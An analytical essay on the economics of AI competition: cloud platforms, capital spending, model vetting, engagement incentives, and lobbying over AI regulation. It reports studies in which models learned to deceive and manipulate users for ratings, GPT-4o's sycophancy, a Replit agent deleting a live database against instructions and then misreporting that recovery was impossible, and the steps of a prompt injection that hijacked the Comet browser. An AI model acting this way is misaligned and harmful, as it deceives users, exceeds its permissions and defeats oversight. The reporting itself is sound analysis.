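Models and computing are complements, so when models get cheaper, customers buy more computing. Suppose a business spends $100 a month on AI, with $60 going to the lab and $40 to the cloud company for computing and storage. If competition cuts the lab's charge for the same work to $20, the business can buy two-thirds more work with its $100, and the cloud company's revenue rises to about $67.

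On June 14, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in a post on X that a few large models could capture most of the value in AI. He advised companies to keep their data, tests and workflows outside any one model. Writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, Sofi thinks the advice is sensible but notes that those assets then tend to end up in a cloud such as Microsoft's, which can be harder to leave than a model. British regulators found that technical barriers, software licensing and fees for moving data out all lock customers in.

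Nadella went further on the July call, saying that "every model is substitutable" in the system Microsoft was building and that customers should be able to swap any model at any time. Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset; Warns against OpenAI-Anthropic dominance* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that AI should become a commodity.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, makes a weaker claim. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. But he also expects them to have different strengths, such as coding, speed or cost, and most customers to use several. That market would have many good suppliers, but their products would differ. Amazon already held this view in December 2024, when it launched its own Nova models and Fortune (2024) described it as betting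 that there is "never going to be one tool".

Nadella has been less consistent. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he said in October 2025 that Microsoft had to fund its own models because they would set the company apart in the long run. Models can't easily do that if they are interchangeable.

### The race to build

Judging by what they build, these companies seem to be racing hard, but over computing capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending plans, and most of that spending goes to data centers and the chips inside them.

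| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and plans to spend 72% more in 2026. It is installing more than 6,000 AI chips a day. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter and expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

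The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion. 罗 (2026) reports in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* that Google's parent, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

In October Jassy came close to calling the spending a race when he told investors that spreading it over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in". Amazon has also described itself as "smack in the middle of this land rush".

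Not all of this spending is due to the race, though. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon earnings preview* that AWS had already booked its capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, and even a company with no rivals would build more if customers were waiting.

Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence on its earnings calls. In October, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned it. Jassy talked instead about AWS becoming a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. Executives may choose their words to suit investors, so these counts are weak evidence of what they privately believe. But they suggest that a company can justify enormous AI spending without promising a decisive lead in models. It hopes instead for a lasting advantage from customers who find its cloud hard to leave.

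### What happens if the chips sit idle

Google expects its servers to last about six years. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of servers with the same lifespan. They cost the company $10 billion a year whether or not anyone uses them. Fully rented, they bring in $16 billion a year and use $2 billion of electricity, for a profit of $4 billion. If a quarter sit idle, revenue falls to $12 billion and electricity to $1.5 billion, leaving a profit of $500 million.

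A cloud company with idle chips has a strong reason to sell whatever customers will buy. If it holds a popular model back for a month of tests, it loses nearly all the revenue the model would have brought in. During a shortage it can be choosier, because other customers will rent the same chips and it loses very little by waiting. Cloud companies are therefore under the least pressure to list models quickly now, while chips are scarce, and the pressure will grow if they build more capacity than customers need.

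Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in July that the company could adjust its capital spending if demand weakened. About two-thirds of that spending went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which Microsoft can stop ordering fairly quickly. That should limit the damage from a glut, but it doesn't help with chips already installed.

Nadella said on the same call that everyone in the industry was reading a book about 1873, the year a financial panic hit America's overbuilt railroads. Narayanan and Kapur recount that American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up with demand.

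### How cloud money reaches the frontier

A cloud company can speed up frontier labs without training a frontier model itself. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of its Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts for training and running models. By April, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

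Microsoft says it doesn't want to depend on such deals. In June, Nadella argued that the labs would eventually build their own infrastructure, as 卜 reports. In October, he dismissed growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" as not a real business, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

Yet Microsoft's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet earned, depends heavily on OpenAI. The backlog grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. Even if none of the previous year's backlog of about $368 billion had come from OpenAI, 25% growth would bring the other customers' total to only $461 billion. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least $217 billion, or about a third of the backlog. According to a summary of the *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, OpenAI signed up in 2025 for an extra $250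 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and much of its share probably comes from that deal.

Contracts like these make it more expensive for a lab to slow down. If OpenAI's $250 billion commitment were spread evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $2.1 billion a month whether or not it had a new model to sell. It could use the computing for safety research, but that research wouldn't bring in the money to cover the payments.

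Cloud companies also invest in labs that spend the money on computing from those same companies. CNAS warns that such circular financing may concentrate the market further. It can also make frontier training look cheap to the investor. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all renting the company's chips, the stake costs the company $10 billion if other customers would have paid that much for them. If the chips would have sat idle, the only extra cost is perhaps $2 billion for electricity and staff. A glut could therefore lead cloud companies to put more money into frontier training just as demand from ordinary customers was falling.

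Cloud money might also pay for more safety work. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources can lead to more safety work when there are few labs.

### Hedging with stakes and in-house models

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025. That gives it a fairly weak reason to want OpenAI's models to stay expensive. If price competition cost OpenAI $10 billion a year in profit, Microsoft's share of the loss would be $2.7 billion. Microsoft's cloud division keeps 41% of sales as operating profit, so $6.6 billion in extra sales would offset that loss, and Azure's sales already exceed $100 billion a year.

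Microsoft also recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. An investor in two rival labs gains less when one overtakes the other, because its stake in the lab that falls behind may lose value. If such investors had much say in how labs behave, they might ease the race.

Microsoft's own MAI models mostly compete on cost. Nadella said that one of them did about as well as GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks for much less money, and that another had cut chip costs for voice features in Microsoft's business software by 89%. Microsoft doesn't need the best model to replace an expensive supplier this way.

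Microsoft's security model fits this picture less well. Nadella said that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, combined with a team of security agents, outperformed Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. The system was in private preview at the time. The extra agents make the comparison uneven, but Anthropic held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, so a company trying only to save money may still reproduce a dangerous capability cheaply.

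Amazon is the best example of a company that doesn't need to lead. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it has its own models, including Ergo, an open model that is months behind the frontier. Yet AWS grew by 39% in the year to September, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Part of that growth came from renting chips to frontier labs and reselling their models, so Amazon can do well without leading partly because other companies are racing.

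Google trains frontier models and sells computing to its rivals, including Anthropic. A company convinced that the first lab to finish would take everything would be unlikely to supply its rivals. But Google may be selling to them because the business is growing so fast. Its cloud revenue grew by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, while its search business grew by 12%. When a customer chooses Anthropic over Gemini, Google can still earn money from the computing. That ought to make it more patient than OpenAI, but Google also released its main Gemini models closer together in 2026 than in 2025.

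### Who checks a model before a customer uses it

Microsoft takes more responsibility for some models in its catalog than for others. It reviews and supports the models it sells under its own terms, while models from partners and the wider community come under their suppliers' terms. Microsoft couldn't examine every model closely anyway, because 50 teams each testing one model a week would need more than four years to test 11,000 models.

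The platforms also supply filters. Microsoft has a standard one for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon's, Bedrock Guardrails, lets customers choose what to block. One filter can cover models from many makers, so a careless lab's model can have the same outer protection as a careful lab's. But these filters were built largely to keep a company's chatbot from offending people or going off topic, so they may miss a technical question about growing a pathogen that doesn't look hateful or violent.

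Agents need other controls because they can take actions as well as generate text. In the third quarter, Amazon previewed Strands Box, a tool that lets developers limit what an agent can do and access. Microsoft's Agent 365, which extends a company's existing security rules to its agents, had nearly 40 million agents registered by July. Both tools rely on customers to write sensible rules.

Buyers can compare models on safety to some extent. In 2025 Microsoft added safety scores to Foundry's rankings, next to quality, cost and speed. The scores come from public tests, such as ones that check whether a model gives harmful answers. They don't measure how thoroughly a lab looked for hidden problems. Nadella said customers look for "quality, latency, cost, and compliance" in a model.

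Software increasingly chooses which model to use. In the third quarter, 90% of queries to Microsoft's Copilot assistant used an automatic mode that picks a model for the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Nadella said that this makes models compete for every prompt. Automatic selection could also penalize caution. Anthropic's early safety classifiers made its model refuse slightly more harmless requests, an increase that a human buyer would hardly notice. But a router that counted refusals as failures could detect it, and would send work to a rival's model whenever the two were otherwise equal. Microsoft hasn't said that its router does this.

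Nadella has presented the ability to get around refusals as a selling point. Discussing the Hugging Face attack, in which hosted models refused to help the victim, he said "you can't be subject to the refusals of one model". That is reasonable for a company under attack. But if five models on a platform each independently refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time, someone who tries all five has a 23% chance of getting an answer. Real models tend to refuse the same things, so the true figure would probably be lower.

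A cloud company is well placed to catch someone doing this. OpenAI and Anthropic each see only the requests that reach their own models, but the platform could spot one account putting the same question to both companies' models. It would have to inspect its customers' traffic to do so, and businesses choose these platforms partly to keep their data private.

### Models that platforms listed, delayed or removed

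Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 model on its platform in January 2025, nine days after its release, and said it had already red-teamed the model. In CAISI's tests that September, DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Microsoft's customers may have had better protection, because those tests left out any filters a cloud company adds. Still, nine days was little time to test a new model from an unfamiliar lab, and interest in R1 was at its height.

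Microsoft was slower with Grok 4. The model came out in July 2025, the same week that Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and Microsoft didn't make it generally available on its platform until late September. In November 2025 Google removed its own Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

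Both companies were responding to public embarrassment. Platforms seem less troubled by dangers that only specialists notice. Amazon sells Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on Bedrock, even though outside testers found weak safeguards against hacking in K3 and unusually strong hacking skills in GLM-5.3. Amazon may have tested both models and added its own filters, but an earnings release would be unlikely to mention that.

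Refusing to list GLM-5.3 might also have achieved little, because attackers can run an open model on their own computers. On Bedrock, Amazon can at least close their accounts. The stronger reason for caution is that ordinary customers may assume a model on Amazon's platform is safe to put in charge of an agent.

A rule requiring cloud companies to test the most capable models before listing them could reach much of the market through a few companies. Sofi puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 28%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 14%. If the rule applied to all three, none would lose customers to the other two by being careful. The rule would not cover downloaded models or whatever the labs sell directly. CNAS suggests that governments could impose such duties by attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. A company that plans to spend $220 billion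 in a year, largely on data centers, would have a strong reason to accept those conditions.

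## Does competition for users move the harm into products?

An application company that buys its models from a cloud platform can switch to a better one within days, but so can its rivals, so switching gives it little lasting advantage. Rivals can't buy its users' habit of opening the app, or the conversations and preferences the app has stored, from the same platform.

Suppose a companion chatbot app charges $10 a month, spends $4 of that running the model, and keeps the average user for five months. It earns $30 per user. If it finds a way to keep users for seven months, it earns $42, the same as if they still stayed five months but the model's monthly cost fell to $1.60. Rivals would find the users' added attachment harder to copy than a cheaper model, which they would soon have too and could use to cut their prices.

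How a company makes money affects what it wants from its users. On a flat subscription, someone who sends twice as many messages costs more to serve and pays nothing extra, so the company wants the person to renew but not necessarily to chat for longer. If each message instead costs 1 cent to serve and brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue, every extra message earns the company a cent. OpenAI, which had relied mainly on subscription revenue, began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

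These incentives can change a product without anyone intending harm. Developers typically test two versions on small groups of users and keep the one that does better on measures such as return visits or approving ratings. If flattery improves those results, it stays in, and the next round of tests starts from that version.

### Renting a model or training one

A company that rents a model from a supplier controls the product around it. The company writes the instructions that go with each request, decides which tools the model can use and what the app remembers, and can add filters. It has much less control over how the model is trained, and the supplier's updates can change how the product behaves. For example, Replit, which sells a coding agent, has relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models.

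OpenAI and Meta train the models in their own consumer apps, so they can also use people's reactions in training. This shapes a model's behavior more strongly than any instruction written by a company that rents its model.

Open weights let much smaller companies do something similar without paying to train a large model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this with GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters. Chai trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. At each turn, the app generated several replies and sent the one with the best prediction. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai was measuring engagement, so these figures don't show whether its users were better or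 worse off.

### What happens when a model learns from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, is the most direct experiment on this. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for positive feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

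An ordinary product test could easily miss this. If a company tries such a model on 10,000 people, 9,800 may notice no difference, while the 200 vulnerable ones rate it higher than before. The average rating rises, so the change looks like an improvement. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another AI model to screen out bad answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

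El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both papers used AI models to simulate the audience, and real people may be harder to fool or may respond to other tricks.

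Real people do seem to reward flattery, though. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on such ratings would train its model to give worse advice.

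In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. When the researchers reproduced these tactics in experiments, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more likely to say they would quit the app. One of the six apps, designed for mental wellness, used no such tactics. The study can't show whether the other companies trained their chatbots to do this or the chatbots learned it from fiction and human conversation.

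The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to chat, so the result may reflect lonely people chatting more. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites this result as support for research on addiction among teenagers, but the result is not strong enough to support it.

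### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their warning about approval ratings, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

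OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

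A small change in weighting can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.72. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71, and training pushes the model toward it in every similar conversation.

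Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

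The company therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease. It went with the scores, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic, saying that odd models are common during development and that relying on a tester's impression feels risky when the other scores look good.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in a first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

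OpenAI then changed its process so that behavior problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws could block a launch even if user trials went well. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention competitors, and a company without any could also have misread its ratings. But the trial measured what people liked over a short period, and that also decides whether they try another chatbot. Customers didn't reliably punish the flattery. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August, users protested until it came back. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, OpenAI retired several versions of the model in February 2026.

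### Character.AI and the suits over minors

Character.AI's whole product was conversation with invented characters, some of whom presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun. A startup has less reputation to lose, so the first company to offer a risky kind of product may well be one with little money to compensate the people it harms.

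In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. In November the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, because the case never reached a verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle it and four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Several states also investigated Character.AI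 and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Character.AI trained its own models until August 2024, when Google hired back both founders and Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models. Setzer had died that February, so his case can't show that using other developers' models makes a companion app more dangerous. It does show that the risk can come from the product itself, which offered teenagers a companion that was always available and stayed in character.

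Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company planned to sell private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, along with its risk scores for users it had flagged. The first bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and the proposed contract put no limits on what the bidder could do with the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the company had promised users that it wouldn't sell their data.

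On December 2 the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The same bidder offered over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of its technology and for certain legal claims. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports that the sale now excludes minors' accounts and data. The sale still needed a judge's approval at a hearing in December.

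If all 21 million accounts had been included, the buyer would have paid about $1.50 for each, and that price would also have covered the brand and the models. Companies have a reason to collect conversations because stored conversations help an app keep its users. When a price war or a wave of lawsuits drives a company out of business, its creditors have a reason to sell those conversations. The limits on minors' use may also end after the sale. The company adopted them voluntarily, and the states fear that a new owner could reverse them.

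### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under its rules, the chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

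Reuters also reported, citing two people who had worked on the chatbots, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a company loosened its limits to make a product more engaging. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and it doesn't show that Zuckerberg approved the rules about children. Austin, who left Meta in March 2025, suggests that judgment may also have suffered because the company had cut back many of the teams responsible for ethics and civil rights to become more efficient.

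Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters until it had built a new version.

Public exposure led to quick changes, but customers couldn't have caused them on their own because parents didn't know the rules existed. Meta's $18 billion child-safety settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 covered Facebook and Instagram, not these chatbot rules.

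### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, and Texas followed on October 23. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't.

The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed people's delusions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat its sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as attempts to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida also alleges that the memory feature, which was on by default, drew people into using ChatGPT more and more by creating the illusion of a personal connection. According to Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users*, the state further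 alleges that flattering users produced more training data and raised OpenAI's valuation.

These claims are still allegations. OpenAI has admitted that one update was sycophantic and that user ratings probably contributed to it. The states go much further, claiming that OpenAI deliberately built flattery into ChatGPT to keep people hooked. They will have a strong case if internal documents show that staff chose a more flattering model because people used it more, but intent will be harder to prove if the documents show only the mistake OpenAI has described. Investigators are looking for such documents. New York and California are leading a separate investigation by several states, and New York has demanded records on advertising, engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

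The number of suits is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The Texas suit also has a political side. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, is funding the Senate campaign of the attorney general who brought the suit.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and that all the incidents in the October suits may have happened before then. The watchdog group Common Sense Media later found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

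### Agents with too much access

Makers of coding tools and AI browsers compete more on how much work their products can do unsupervised than on companionship. A tool that requires approval 20 times during a task feels slower than one that never does, and a buyer may not see the value of those approvals until something goes wrong.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no further changes. Its output then wrongly stated that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

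Switching to another model might have made the deletion less likely, but any model can misread an instruction. Removing the agent's access to the live data was a more reliable fix, and only Replit could do that for all its customers. An application company can therefore cause serious harm even with a model that the model's developer has tested well.

AI browsers have a related weakness called prompt injection, in which instructions planted on a web page hijack the browser. In August 2025 researchers at Brave demonstrated this in Comet, the browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted it on Reddit. Perplexity issued a fix, which Brave found incomplete. Brave makes a rival browser, so it had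 a reason to publicize the flaw, but anyone could follow its steps.

Two months later OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas. Its head of security wrote at the time that prompt injection was still unsolved. The company added protections, such as a mode in which the agent can't access the user's accounts, but didn't wait for a solution. If it had waited, people who wanted an AI browser would have used Comet or another rival with the same weakness.

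### When customers reward care

Application companies also have reasons to be more careful than the labs that supply them. They deal with customers directly and are named in the lawsuits, and they can drop a supplier whose model causes problems. In Tsoy's theoretical model, competition for customers even leads application companies to invest more in safety than is best for their industry's profits.

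Coding tools fit this account fairly well. Lemkin noticed the missing database at once, complained publicly, and could have moved to a competitor. That gave Replit a strong reason to respond quickly, and it acted within days.

However, Tsoy's result depends on errors costing the company money. A travel agency pays when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, but a companion app may earn more when its chatbot flatters a lonely user or makes it harder to say goodbye. In that case, competition rewards the harm, and being able to switch suppliers doesn't help, because a company that tests several models on its users may pick the most flattering one. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety requirement raises investment, and such a rule would be more useful for companion apps than for coding tools.

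Lawsuits can change that calculation, but mainly for companies with enough to lose. The winning bids for Character.AI's assets totaled about $52 million, while Meta's child-safety settlement was nearly 350 times as large.

Competition for users therefore mostly worsens harms that users don't notice or don't mind at first, such as flattery, emotional dependence and the collection of intimate data. It also encourages companies to give agents more access than is safe, although customers push back when they see the damage.

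Competition for users does much less to change whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a thief can steal its weights. Those dangers depend mainly on what the developer trained and how well it protects the weights. If a companion app stopped manipulating its users, the model underneath would still have the same dangerous knowledge. With agents, the harm depends on both the model and the product. If the developer hasn't made the model resist hijacking, the damage depends on how many email accounts, databases and computers application companies have connected it to.

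## How these firms lobby on rules for AI models

When an AI agent deletes a database or a chatbot misleads a patient, lawmakers could hold the model's developer, the company that built the product, or the user responsible. Companies that gain from cheap models generally don't want the developer held responsible. They ask for rules on particular uses of AI, such as fraud or biased lending, and for new laws only once someone has shown that existing ones don't cover a harm. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI startups, summarizes this position as regulating AI's use and not its development.

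### Why duties on developers weigh most on open weights

A developer that releases open weights gives up control of the copies, so it cannot charge users enough to cover the risk of being held liable.

Suppose 1,000 companies modify an open model, and each modified version has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster. If the law holds the original developer liable for modified versions, its expected liability is $10 million a year. A company with 1,000 paying customers could cover that by charging each one an extra $10,000 a year, and it could turn away the riskiest ones. The open developer can't do either, because it doesn't bill its users or know who they are.

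Supporters of use-based rules argue that only the user knows what a model is for. A model that can find software flaws can help a hospital's security staff or a thief. If developers had to prevent every bad use of a model they no longer control, their only safe choice would be not to release it, so the requirement would effectively ban open weights without lawmakers having voted on a ban.

This argument is persuasive for harms that a court can trace and put right, but much weaker for catastrophes. Someone planning to release a pathogen already faces life in prison, so another rule on uses won't deter them, and if regulators wait for proven harm, people will already have died. Testing is also cheaper when the developer does it. If a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $100,000, the developer can run it once, while 1,000 users running it separately would spend $100 million.

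A law can avoid much of the conflict by requiring only what developers can do before release, such as testing a model and publishing the results. American state laws have moved toward this approach, and some of the opposition has softened.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. They would also have stayed responsible for versions of their models that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. After complaints about open weights, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

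Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed California's SB 1047, partly because of its effect on open models. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings, which is close to the argument for regulating how models are used rather than the models themselves.

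Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not impose a shutdown requirement, compulsory audits or new liability for what others do with a model. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or made a similar agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

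SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation. GPT-5 brought OpenAI about $6 billion in revenue in four months, or roughly $1 million every half hour.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version drops the bar on release and cuts the maximum fine to $3 million, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In both states, industry opponents lost the vote but won most of what they wanted on liability and control.

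### Mistral, Meta and the European rules

In late 2023 the European Union was close to adopting its AI Act when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral, whose adviser Cédric O had been France's minister for digital affairs, had lobbied for this. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should regulate products rather than the models underneath them.

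Negotiators settled on two tiers of rules. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they fall in the upper tier.

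Less than three months after the deal, Mistral released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some European legislators felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's champion of openness. Mistral may still have been sincere, since a small company may need income from a closed model to pay for open ones. But the episode shows that a company's stance on openness may be a poor predictor of whether its next model will be open.

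The Commission later addressed modified models in its July 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties cover only the modification. This removes some of the uncertainty for people who build on open weights. Models with commercial restrictions in their licenses can't receive the open-source exemptions, so Muse Spark Open, with its limited commercial terms, probably wouldn't qualify.

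That same month the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the law and find its own way to show that it does. An interest in cheap models can't fully explain the refusal, because Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral share that interest and still signed.

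### Attempts to override the states

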